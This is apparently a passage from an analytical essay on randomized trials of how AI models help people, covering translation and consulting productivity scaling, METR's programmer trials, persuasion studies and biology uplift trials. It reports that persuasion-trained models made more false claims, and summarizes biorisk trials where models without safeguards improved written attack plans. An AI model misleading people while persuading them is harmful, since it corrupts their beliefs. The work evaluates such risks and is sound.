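Randomizing access to a chatbot doesn't randomize the quality of its answers either. People who ask clear questions probably get better answers and would also write better reports without help, so differences between users may explain part of the gap between 80 and 60. This problem doesn't arise with the hospital models, because their output depends only on recorded patient information and researchers compare patients with the same recorded information. With a chatbot, researchers would have to compare people who asked similar questions and were equally skilled.

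A conversation also has many turns. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) points out that if researchers replace an answer in a stored conversation, the user's recorded reaction no longer applies. The user might have replied differently, which would have changed the later answers. If two chatbots have an independent 80% chance of giving equivalent answers at each turn, they will match throughout only 11% of ten-turn conversations (0.8¹⁰).

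The method is more promising for AI tools that choose from a short list. Suppose an assistant reads a customer's first message and picks one of 30 standard problems for the support agent to consider. Researchers could run a new version on the stored messages from an old trial, find where it picks the same problem as before, and have experts judge which choices were correct. They could then calculate bounds on the new version's effect before any agent used it. To do this for an assistant that writes the whole reply, they would also have to assume that replies in the same category have the same effect.

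## Do people gain more when they are given a better model?

Bounds calculated from an old trial depend on assumptions about how people would respond to a model they never used. Researchers can study the effect of better models more directly by randomly assigning participants in one study to models that differ in age or capability. If people do better with the stronger models, a line fitted to the results might predict how well they will do with the next one.

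Comparing a 2024 study of one model with a 2026 study of another is a poor way to tell whether the better model helps people more, because results also vary a lot between studies for other reasons. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if effects vary as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeats of METR's trial could find that programmers take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even without any progress in AI.

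Within one study, random assignment makes the users of each model alike on average, so differences in their results that are larger than chance would produce come from the models. Random assignment does not show how much each attribute of the models contributed to those differences.

### Translators with thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) hired 300 professional translators through two freelance websites and randomly assigned each to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Participants translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale.

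Having any model cut the average time from 601 to 414 seconds and raised the average grade by 0.20 points, though chance could explain the rise in grades. The differences between models were clearer. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was associated with 12.3% less time and a grade 0.25 points higher.

Translators who had been slow on a first text without AI saved about 90 seconds per tenfold increase, and fast ones saved about 21. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, which makes the slow group's gain look more than four times as large. But both percentages are calculated from roughly the same average time. Slow translators take longer, so the difference is smaller when each group's savings are compared with its own time.

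The same results show how a straight line can fail outside the data. The gap between slow and fast translators shrinks by 69 seconds with each tenfold increase in training operations. If that trend continued, the gap would reach zero at about 10³⁰ operations, and beyond that slow translators would overtake fast ones. The models in the study were trained with up to about 10²⁵ operations, but Merali forecast the effects of models trained with 10³⁰, which might be available by 2030. The forecast also assumed that larger models would improve other kinds of work in the same proportions as translation.

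### Consultants, data analysts and managers

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied other kinds of work, again using 13 models, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, managers had to correct an analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece, using two documents from the International Monetary Fund. Participants earned 15 dollars for an acceptable answer and another 15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

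In the main result, participants finished 8% faster for each year of progress in the models (95% interval 0.5% to 14.8%, p about 0.04). About a third of the sample had no AI, and the analysis treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The 8% therefore reflects any effect of having AI at all, as well as any improvement from older to newer models.

Suppose people take 30 minutes to do a task without AI, and 25 minutes with any of three models, released 12, 24 and 36 months after ChatGPT. The three models help equally. But if we put the people without AI at month zero, a straight line fitted to the four averages falls by 1.5 minutes a year, or almost 6%. Some or all of the 8% could therefore come from having any AI, rather than from having a better model.

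The study's analysis of training compute avoids this problem because it includes only people who had a model. Among these 316 people, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time (p ≈ 0.31, 95% interval from 16% less to 6% more). The interval includes both no improvement and the 12.3% that translators saved.

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time savings to compute and the remaining 44% to better algorithms. The 44% comes from subtracting the compute estimate from the yearly estimate, but only the yearly estimate includes people without AI. The 44% may therefore include part of the difference between having AI and not having it, which is unrelated to improvements in algorithms.

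Participants could only exchange text with their model, which had few tools. Some tasks required more than that, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting figures from several documents of over 100 pages. On these "agentic" tasks, AI access raised total earnings by $0.34 per minute, compared with $1.58 on tasks that only required analysis and writing.

The paper also reports that newer models improved speed less on agentic tasks than on other tasks, by 4.8% a year compared with 10.7%. This difference nearly disappears when the analysis adjusts for participants' backgrounds, which changes the figures to about 9.6% and 10.5%. In any case, a model that can open the spreadsheet and send the email itself removes the obstacle that participants faced, so these results are a poor guide to how much agents would help the same people.

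### Why didn't better drafts lead to better work?

For the tasks without tools, Merali also had models do the work alone, and graders marked the results by the same standard. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute. The weakest models scored about as well as people without AI, who averaged 3.52, and the strongest scored between 5 and 6 or higher. But people who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had.

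Chance is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. The estimated slope for assisted work is −0.03 points per tenfold increase, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.27. The difference between the two slopes is 0.54 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, and a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time if the two slopes were equal. But the interval for assisted work just includes the 0.25 points that translators gained, so the two studies do not clearly disagree about whether better models improve people's work.

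Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves. Participants raised the grades of weak models' drafts from about 3.5 to 4.3, but lowered the best drafts to the same level. The paper also suggests that people settle for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the model. The bonus gave them a reason to settle, because a grade of 7 paid no more than a 5.

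The bonus alone can't explain the results. The average grade was 4.35, below the 5 needed for the bonus, and people who wanted the bonus for the least effort could have handed in a strong model's draft unchanged. They would then have scored higher with better models. The bonus could explain the results only if people also misjudged which drafts were good enough. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly offering some participants more money for every additional point.

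Participants may also never have received the excellent drafts. The grades for models working alone measure what a model produces when given the whole task, but participants wrote their own prompts and may have left out instructions or asked for help with only one part. Others may have hardly used the model. If half the participants had handed in the model's work and the other half had ignored it, the slope would be about 0.26, just inside the interval. Light use and poor prompts together could therefore produce nearly flat grades even if no one made a good draft worse.

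A medical trial provides evidence that much of a model's ability can be lost when people use it through conversation. Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the patient might have and what the patient should do. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the comparison group, any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group.

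In the conversations, users often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations in which another AI played the patient predicted these failures. A better model might add little under these conditions. If users kept the same proportion of the model's correct answers, even a perfect model would raise their success rate only from 34.5% to about 36%.

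Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If people spoil good drafts because they can't recognize them, the next model's better drafts may be wasted too. If they write poor prompts, a model that asks for missing details or reads the files itself could help immediately. If the bonus discouraged further work, an employer who rewards excellent reports may see gains that did not appear in the study. Researchers can distinguish the first two explanations by grading both the last draft each participant received and the version the participant handed in. A lower grade for the version handed in would show that the participant had spoiled the draft, while a poor draft from a strong model would suggest that the prompt was poor.

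Experts may still improve a model's work by revising it rather than leaving it untouched. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Meeting that standard is much harder than beating people recruited online at a 26-minute exercise.

### Persuasion across models

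In persuasion experiments, researchers measure people's beliefs without requiring them to use the model's output for a task. For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages about ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size added less. The most advanced models at the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

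The larger models were more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. This may explain why persuasiveness rose more slowly as models got larger, because once nearly all of a model's messages are coherent and on topic, a larger model can't improve much in that respect. A straight line fitted to only the smaller models would have overestimated how persuasive the larger ones were.

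Hackenburg and colleagues later studied conversations between 76,977 participants and 19 models about 707 political issues. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than increasing the size of the model. A forecast based only on how persuasion rose with size would have missed these gains, because a developer can retrain or instruct a model without making it larger.

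The more persuasive versions also made more false claims. We therefore can't use a forecast of persuasion to predict how well informed people will be afterwards, even though both outcomes come from the same conversations.

### One research task with two recent models

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Participants with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

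The design avoids several problems in the studies above. A program's running time is easy to measure, so nobody has to grade an essay. The design also has no group without AI, which helps because the people who rely most on AI may decline to take part if they might have to work without it, as METR (2026) reported of its trials with software developers. *Cyborg uplift studies* argues that forecasters need more measurements like this of how long a person and an AI take when they work together.

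The figure of 1.8 is a ratio of hours worked, not of results, so it is easy to misread. In an invented example, a program takes 60 minutes to run. People with the old model cut that to 40 minutes after four hours of work, but only to 38 after eight, because they have already found the easy improvements. If people with the new model reach 38 minutes after 4.4 hours, they have worked 1.8 times as fast. But at that point, their program runs less than two minutes faster than the other group's. If progress were steady, the same ratio would correspond to a much larger difference in results.

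The ratio also counts only active human time. If a model works by itself for an hour while the participant does something else, that hour isn't counted, though it may still delay the project. And because everybody did the same task, the pilot can't be used to estimate how the advantage varies between tasks. Making a program faster suits an agent particularly well, because it can run each version and immediately see whether the change helped. An agent can't check a research idea or a strategy report as easily. Finally, 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6, so people who now have no AI would gain a different amount, even if their tasks all resembled this one.

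Anthropic released both models in 2026, but the 45% reduction in time would take more than seven years at the 8% a year that Merali estimated. The two figures measure different things, because the pilot also converts better results into hours saved. The pilot was also a small exploratory study of a single task. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a rate estimated from text chat applies to people who work with agents.

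### A ten-year extrapolation

Merali combines two results to forecast how much AI will raise productivity. The first is that people with AI earned 81.3% more per minute, apart from bonuses. The second is the 8% yearly reduction in time. If the reduction continues, tasks will take 0.92⁵, or 66%, of today's time after five years, so the gain over people without AI will be

1.813/0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.75, or 175%

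The paper uses this midpoint as an average for the decade. It then multiplies 175% by the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) and by labour's share of costs (57%), which gives a rise in American productivity of about 20%.

The starting figure of 81.3% is less reliable than it looks. It is the average gain divided by the constant from a regression that adjusts for profession and task. Such a constant normally describes one reference group, not the average person without AI. Without the adjustment, earnings rose by 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47 per minute.

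People with AI took 25.0 minutes on average and people without it took 26.7, a reduction of 6% that chance could easily explain. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than that because a few very fast people raise the average a lot. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes without AI and earn $15, or $0.50 per minute. With AI, one takes 6 minutes and the other takes 50. Their average time falls by only 7%, but they now earn $2.50 and $0.30 per minute, which is 180% more on average. Average earnings per minute is the right measure of output if the fast person stays fast across tasks. If the 6 minutes came from luck or careless work, average time is the better measure.

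The table shows how the five-year forecast changes when we alter one input and leave the other as it is in the paper.

| Input | Gain over people without AI after five years |
|---|---|
| Both inputs as in the paper | 175% |
| Time falls by 0.5% a year, the low end of the interval | 86% |
| Time falls by 14.8% a year, the high end | 304% |
| Earnings per minute start 50% higher with AI | 128% |
| Productivity starts 7% higher, based on average time | 62% |

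The calculation may also count part of the benefit twice. The 81.3% already includes the benefit of going from no AI to AI, and the 8% may include some of it too, because it was estimated from a sample that included people without AI. A forecast should use a yearly rate estimated only among people who had a model.

A separate problem is that the final multiplication uses the 175% increase in output per hour, while the framework is meant to use the average cost saving. At that rate, people need 36% of the time for the same work, so they save 64% of the labour cost. Putting 64% into the formula gives about 7% instead of 20%. The two calculations nearly agree for small improvements, but a saving can't exceed 100%, so the formula can't give more than about 11%.

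These corrections all make the forecast smaller, but the true effect could still be larger than forecast. Merali points out that participants had only basic chatbots and that the forecast ignores new discoveries AI might make possible. If agents save far more time than chatbots did, the rate estimated from the chatbot study will be too low. The earlier translation study used much the same framework and forecast a rise of 6.9%. The newer forecast is almost three times as high, although its estimate of the time saved per tenfold increase in compute was half as large. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the choice of starting figure.

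### When does a slope support a forecast?

A straight line is most useful for predicting the effect of a model similar to those in the study. The number of models then matters as much as the number of people, because each model provides only one point for fitting the line. Merali's 316 participants with AI were spread across 13 models, an average of about 24 per model, so there are only 13 points to fit.

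If the models' true effects scatter around the line, a forecast for a single new model must allow for that scatter. For n models with compute x₁ to xₙ on a logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval extends on either side of the line by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, s is the typical distance of a model from the line, x is the new model's compute, x̄ is the average compute of the old models, and t is 2.2 for 13 models. Suppose the old models are evenly spaced between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations and typically differ from the line by 10%. If the line predicts 20 minutes for a model in the middle of that range, the interval runs from about 16 to 25 minutes. If it predicts 20 minutes for a model at 10²⁷ operations, the interval runs from 15 to 26 minutes, and at 10³⁰ from 13 to 31. These intervals are too narrow if the true relationship isn't a straight line, as was the case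 for persuasion.

Forecasters also have to choose which measure of model progress to put on the horizontal axis. Release dates are easy to know in advance but are a weak guide to what a model can do. Training compute doesn't capture the changes that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive without making them larger. A benchmark score is closer to what users experience but is still a proxy. Even the two models that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities fell short of its employee standard in Hong's tests.

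The slope could also depend on how long people use a model. Merali's participants had one practice attempt, so the results show how well people do with an unfamiliar model. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it less later. If weak models make more such mistakes, the gap between weak and strong models may grow over several weeks. It may instead shrink if people learn to work around a weak model's faults.

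Researchers can check a slope by holding out the results for the newest models and predicting them from the older ones. This resembles real forecasting, which always concerns models beyond the range of the data. With 24 people per model the check would be imprecise, so a study meant for forecasting should assign more of its participants to the newest models. If people use those models as agents but used the older ones through chat, the check may fail even if the line fits the chat results well, because the way people work has changed along with the model.

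## What happened when studies were repeated with newer models?

Few studies randomly assign participants to different models. More often, researchers run a similar trial a year or two later with the models current at the time. By then, participants have more practice, and the alternatives to the studied model have changed. METR ran nearly the same trial twice with programmers, and several teams have tested AI help with biology tasks since 2023.

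### METR's two trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was forbidden, they could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI.

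The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The programmers defined the tasks before the tasks were randomly assigned, so writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look helpful.

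Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, and the researchers warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same projects. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and had 57 participants, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reports the results separately for returning and new programmers.

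| Group | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish that AI saved time. There is stronger evidence that the effect changed between the trials. In the first, tasks with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks without it. For the programmers who returned for the second, the ratio was 0.82, a fall of 31%. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for that fall is 5% to 50%, so the fall is probably not just sampling error. However, the 1.19 figure includes six people who did not return, and AI may have affected them differently.

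For the new programmers, the ratio was 19% lower than in the first trial (interval 2% to 34%). This is weaker evidence of progress because they worked on different and often less mature projects, and effects can vary widely between such trials even when the AI is the same.

### Why does METR distrust the second result?

METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Its main concern is that the trial was missing the people and tasks for which AI helps most.

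More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made some programmers less willing to work without AI.

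Random assignment cannot correct for this, because people choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 80 of them and by 80% on the other 20, so the average saving is 24%. If the programmer submits only the first 80, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%. As AI improves, people may hold back more tasks, so the measured saving could stay flat or fall while the true saving grows.

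METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true benefit. That follows only if programmers can tell where AI helps them most. There is some reason to doubt their expectations, because in the first trial they expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down.

Other problems affected the tasks people did submit. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the tasks that turned out to be longest, the average time without AI is too low and AI looks less helpful than it was. Some also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether AI was allowed, so the trial sometimes compared the time needed to produce different work.

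Agents make it hard to record how long a task takes. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something else while the agent runs for 50 minutes. The task took 75% less time if the programmer records only the 15 minutes, but 8% more if they record all 65. The problem is worse for people who run several agents at once.

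### Did AI help more where programmers expected it to?

METR published its data, so others can partly check the argument about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted, before the random draw, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Estimates also varied between programmers, and the largest reduction was 25%.

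The gap between 12% and 5% fits METR's view that people hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, preferred one that produced a larger gap, and did not calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

TFD also made a rough correction for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks are missing and that AI saves 7 percentage points more on those, which raises the overall figure from 6% to about 9.5%. It also assumes that half of the programmers are missing and resemble the participant with the largest gain. With the same task adjustment, the missing programmers' figure is about 28.5%. Averaging the two groups gives a reduction of roughly 20%.

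TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who held back some tasks, so the share of tasks missing could be much smaller than half. But finishing a task in two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far more than the correction allows for. The trial has little information about such tasks because programmers kept them out of it, which is a failure of overlap.

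### Which parts of the change can the data separate?

At least four things changed between METR's trials, and the data can isolate only a little of one of them.

| Part | What changed | What the data can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Programmers had newer models and made more use of agents | Nothing, because METR did not assign anyone in the second trial to the old tools |
| User skill | Programmers had more practice with AI | Nothing, because practice increased at the same time as the tools improved |
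| Selection | METR recruited new people and paid less, and programmers refused or held back tasks | Separate results for returning programmers remove the effect of new recruits, but not of refusals or missing tasks |
| Comparator | AI was forbidden in both trials, but programmers had become less used to working without it | Nothing, because nobody knows how fast they would have been if they had never used AI |

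Comparing the returning programmers with the new ones in the second trial does not help much. Both groups had access to the same generation of tools, but they worked on different projects, and only the returning programmers had been through METR's training in the first trial. The 14-percentage-point gap between their results could also easily be due to chance.

Even a much better experiment might not give a single answer for how much of the change came from new tools and how much from practice, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose that unpractised programmers take 19% longer with the old tools and 5% longer with the new ones, while practised programmers take 10% longer with the old tools and 18% less time with the new ones. The total change, from unpractised programmers with old tools to practised programmers with new ones, is 37 percentage points. If we change the tools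 first, they account for 14 points and practice for 23. If we add practice first, it accounts for 9 points and the tools for 28. Practice may help more with new tools than it did with old ones, and that extra benefit requires both.

Forecasters need to know how practice and a better model each contributed to the improvement. If it came mostly from practice, other experienced programmers might get it by using AI for longer, even without a better model. If it required both, a company that bought the new tools for beginners would be disappointed at first.

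### How practice changes both sides of the comparison

Practice can also change how well people work without AI. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect. It matters especially for trials like METR's, where the same person does one task with AI and the next without it. An invented example gives the minutes a programmer needs for a typical task.

| Earlier experience | Without AI | With AI |
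|---|---|---|
| Has never used AI | 60 | 66 |
| Is used to AI | 72 | 48 |

In one trial, people new to AI are 10% slower when they use it. In a second trial, after a year of practice, the same people using the same model take 33% less time with AI than without it, 48 minutes instead of 72. The 33% overstates the benefit of AI, because they have also become slower at working without it. If they had never started using AI, they would need 60 minutes, and compared with that they save 20%.

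Nobody has measured whether using AI made METR's programmers slower at working without it. One of them compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could describe lost skill or impatience. Using AI could also make people faster without it, if they learn techniques from it that they can use on their own.

Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing assistance for each decision gives biased estimates when people's behaviour changes in any of three ways: they come to accept an algorithm's advice too readily, they tire of its alerts and ignore them, or they gradually learn when to trust it. The researchers' alternative design gives some people assistance throughout and others none, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing people who have just gained assistance with those who never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing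 them with those who always had it gives the effect of habituation.

This design would resolve many of the questions METR's trials leave open, but it needs people who will work without AI for the whole study. METR expects that assigning each programmer to a single condition would reduce the problem of missing tasks but make refusals worse. Its later fixed-task pilot avoided refusals of this kind by giving everyone AI. Wang and Baiocchi developed the design for algorithms that recommend a single decision, and they note that many language models don't fit this set-up, although the same concepts apply.

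Trust changed during the eight-week biology trial too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants with LLMs were less convinced of the models' usefulness in week eight than in week two, while participants without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. Surveying the LLM users only in week two would have given a more favourable view of the same models.

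### Biology trials from 2023 to 2026

Trials of AI help with biology cover more generations of models than METR's, but each team designed its own tasks, so differences between the results reflect changes in method as well as changes in models. Participants in the early trials produced written work. In 2023, RAND, a research institute, compared attack plans by teams with and without LLMs, and it published the results in 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a similar comparison with individuals. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports written-plan trials with later models and a small laboratory pilot from 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) gives the size of the groups in Anthropic's written trial.

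In every trial in the table, the comparison group had the internet without the studied AI.

| Trial | Participants | AI | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people, in teams | Publicly available LLMs | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers, scored out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
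| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude 4 models without safeguards | Written plans | Much higher scores and fewer critical failures |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 novices | Several LLMs | Questions and coding tasks on a computer | 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory tasks | No sign of a benefit |
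| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory task completed at the first attempt | 3 of 5, against 1 of 5 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026 | 153 novices | Mid-2025 LLMs | Main sequence of laboratory tasks completed | 5.2%, against 6.6% |

On written and computer-based work, the measured benefit went from undetectable to large. Anthropic attributes the difference between RAND's result and its own to better models. That is plausible, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, while RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to answer, so refusals may explain part of the difference.

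OpenAI's trial has the same problem within a single study. Its experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while its students used a version with the ordinary safeguards. The experts' larger gain might be due to their expertise, the version they used, or chance. The trial therefore does not cleanly test whether AI helps experts more than students.

Comparing models within one trial gives better evidence about them. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's safety reports, describes a virology trial that did this. Participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while those using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. This supports the view that newer models help more with planning on paper.

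The laboratory pilots were too small to show a trend. In Anthropic's, both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help. In the trial with ten novices, four people succeeded on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, at least three of those four would be in the AI group by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the comparison group had more than the internet to rely on.

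### Did written plans predict laboratory results?

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that written tests miss physical obstacles, and that studies of people doing the physical work are probably needed to answer sceptics. The closest available comparison is between Anthropic's 2025 written trial and the eight-week laboratory trial. Both trials used models from about the same time, without the usual safeguards. AI greatly improved the written plans, but it did not raise the share of people who completed the main tasks in the laboratory.

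Differences in scoring may explain part of this contrast. A grader can give a plan credit for each good part, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three separate tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each task from 40% to 50%, and success at each task is independent of the others. The average number of tasks completed rises from 1.2 to 1.5, but the share of people who complete all three rises only from 6.4% to 12.5%. With about 76 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the first improvement about 70% of the time and the second about 36%.

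Partial progress in the laboratory did favour the LLM group, which had a larger share of people reach the step at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The written trial therefore predicted the direction of partial progress reasonably well, but it would have been a poor guide to how many people finished.

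In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) report from participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models that the models had often given wrong advice, including at a stage that required only a computer. They offer this as another explanation for the disappointing completion rate, which many readers had blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words.

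The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as passing that stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had gone on to use a workable approach. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the hands-on work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may not apply to everyone, because the people who avoided or noticed the bad advice were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory.

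The reanalysis also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. This affects whether the trial's results transfer, because the next model may remove a bottleneck caused by poor advice but would not remove one caused by people's lack of manual skill. But better advice in reply to an old prompt does not show that a novice would follow it correctly. The reanalysis gives a reason to expect a larger effect if the trial were repeated, but no estimate of its size.

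### Which findings survived?

METR's finding that AI slows experienced programmers down did not hold in late 2025, at least for the programmers who returned for the later study. The first trial may still have been right about early-2025 tools, but many readers wrongly concluded from it that AI slows experienced programmers down in general.

It is harder to tell whether METR's other finding, that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them, holds with newer models. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task, a far larger reduction than the 4% or 18% in the second trial. But the survey and the trial covered different people, and the trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

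People may also report speed correctly and still give a misleading impression of output. If a researcher uses AI to build a data display in one hour instead of ten, the task is ten times as fast. But if the display is worth only two hours of ordinary work, that hour has produced only twice the usual value. Respondents' median estimates of the increase in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

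Some of these answers may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Still, we can't correct today's self-reports by subtracting the 40 points or so by which 16 programmers were wrong in early 2025. That error was measured in particular people using particular tools, so applying it to today's self-reports needs as much justification as applying the slowdown to today's tools.

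In biology, the early finding that LLMs add nothing detectable to written plans did not hold for newer models used without safeguards. More than one study also found that people often get less out of a model than it can do alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with LLMs were far more accurate than novices without them but often did worse than the LLMs alone. The laboratory trial likewise found much less benefit than experts had expected from the models' benchmark scores.

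No comparable study has tested the laboratory trial's main result with newer models. In an account published by METR (2026), one of its researchers notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts. This evidence is a reasonable basis for agreement about mid-2025 models, but a weaker one for agreement about their successors.

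The comparison group's result may stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on any AI model. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work with only the internet. In the trial, 6.6% of that group completed the main sequence. Researchers who test a newer model on the same tasks could use this figure as a rough check on their own comparison group, but they would still need to run one. The trial blocked AI answers in search results, and people who have practised with chatbots for another year may search and learn differently even without access to a chatbot.

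## How should studies be designed and used when the model will soon be replaced?

By the time people can act on a study of an AI model, many of them are using a newer model. How much of the study is still useful depends partly on what they want to conclude from it. Estimates of an effect's exact size go out of date fastest, while other conclusions can last for years. Researchers can also design a study so that more of its results still apply after the model is replaced.

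### Which conclusions last longest?

In an invented example, one AI tool reduces the time a task takes by 25% and another reduces it by 5%. Each new version changes the saving by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and no trend. The table gives the chance that three statements are still true.

| Statement | After one new version | After four |
|---|---|---|
| The first tool saves time | 99% | 89% |
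| The first tool saves between 20% and 30% | 38% | 20% |
| The second tool saves time | 69% | 60% |

The direction of an effect lasts longer than its size, especially if the effect was large. If new versions generally help more than old ones, savings will last longer than the table suggests and losses will disappear sooner, as the slowdown in METR's first trial seems to have done. Estimates of an effect's size often fail to replicate even when the treatment stays the same. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, when researchers in the social and behavioural sciences repeat a study, the new effect is typically less than half as large as the original.

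The most durable findings are those that show an effect can occur. For example, AI tools from early 2025 slowed down some experienced programmers, and results from later models can't change that. This is a reason to check for a slowdown elsewhere, but it isn't evidence of how often one occurs.

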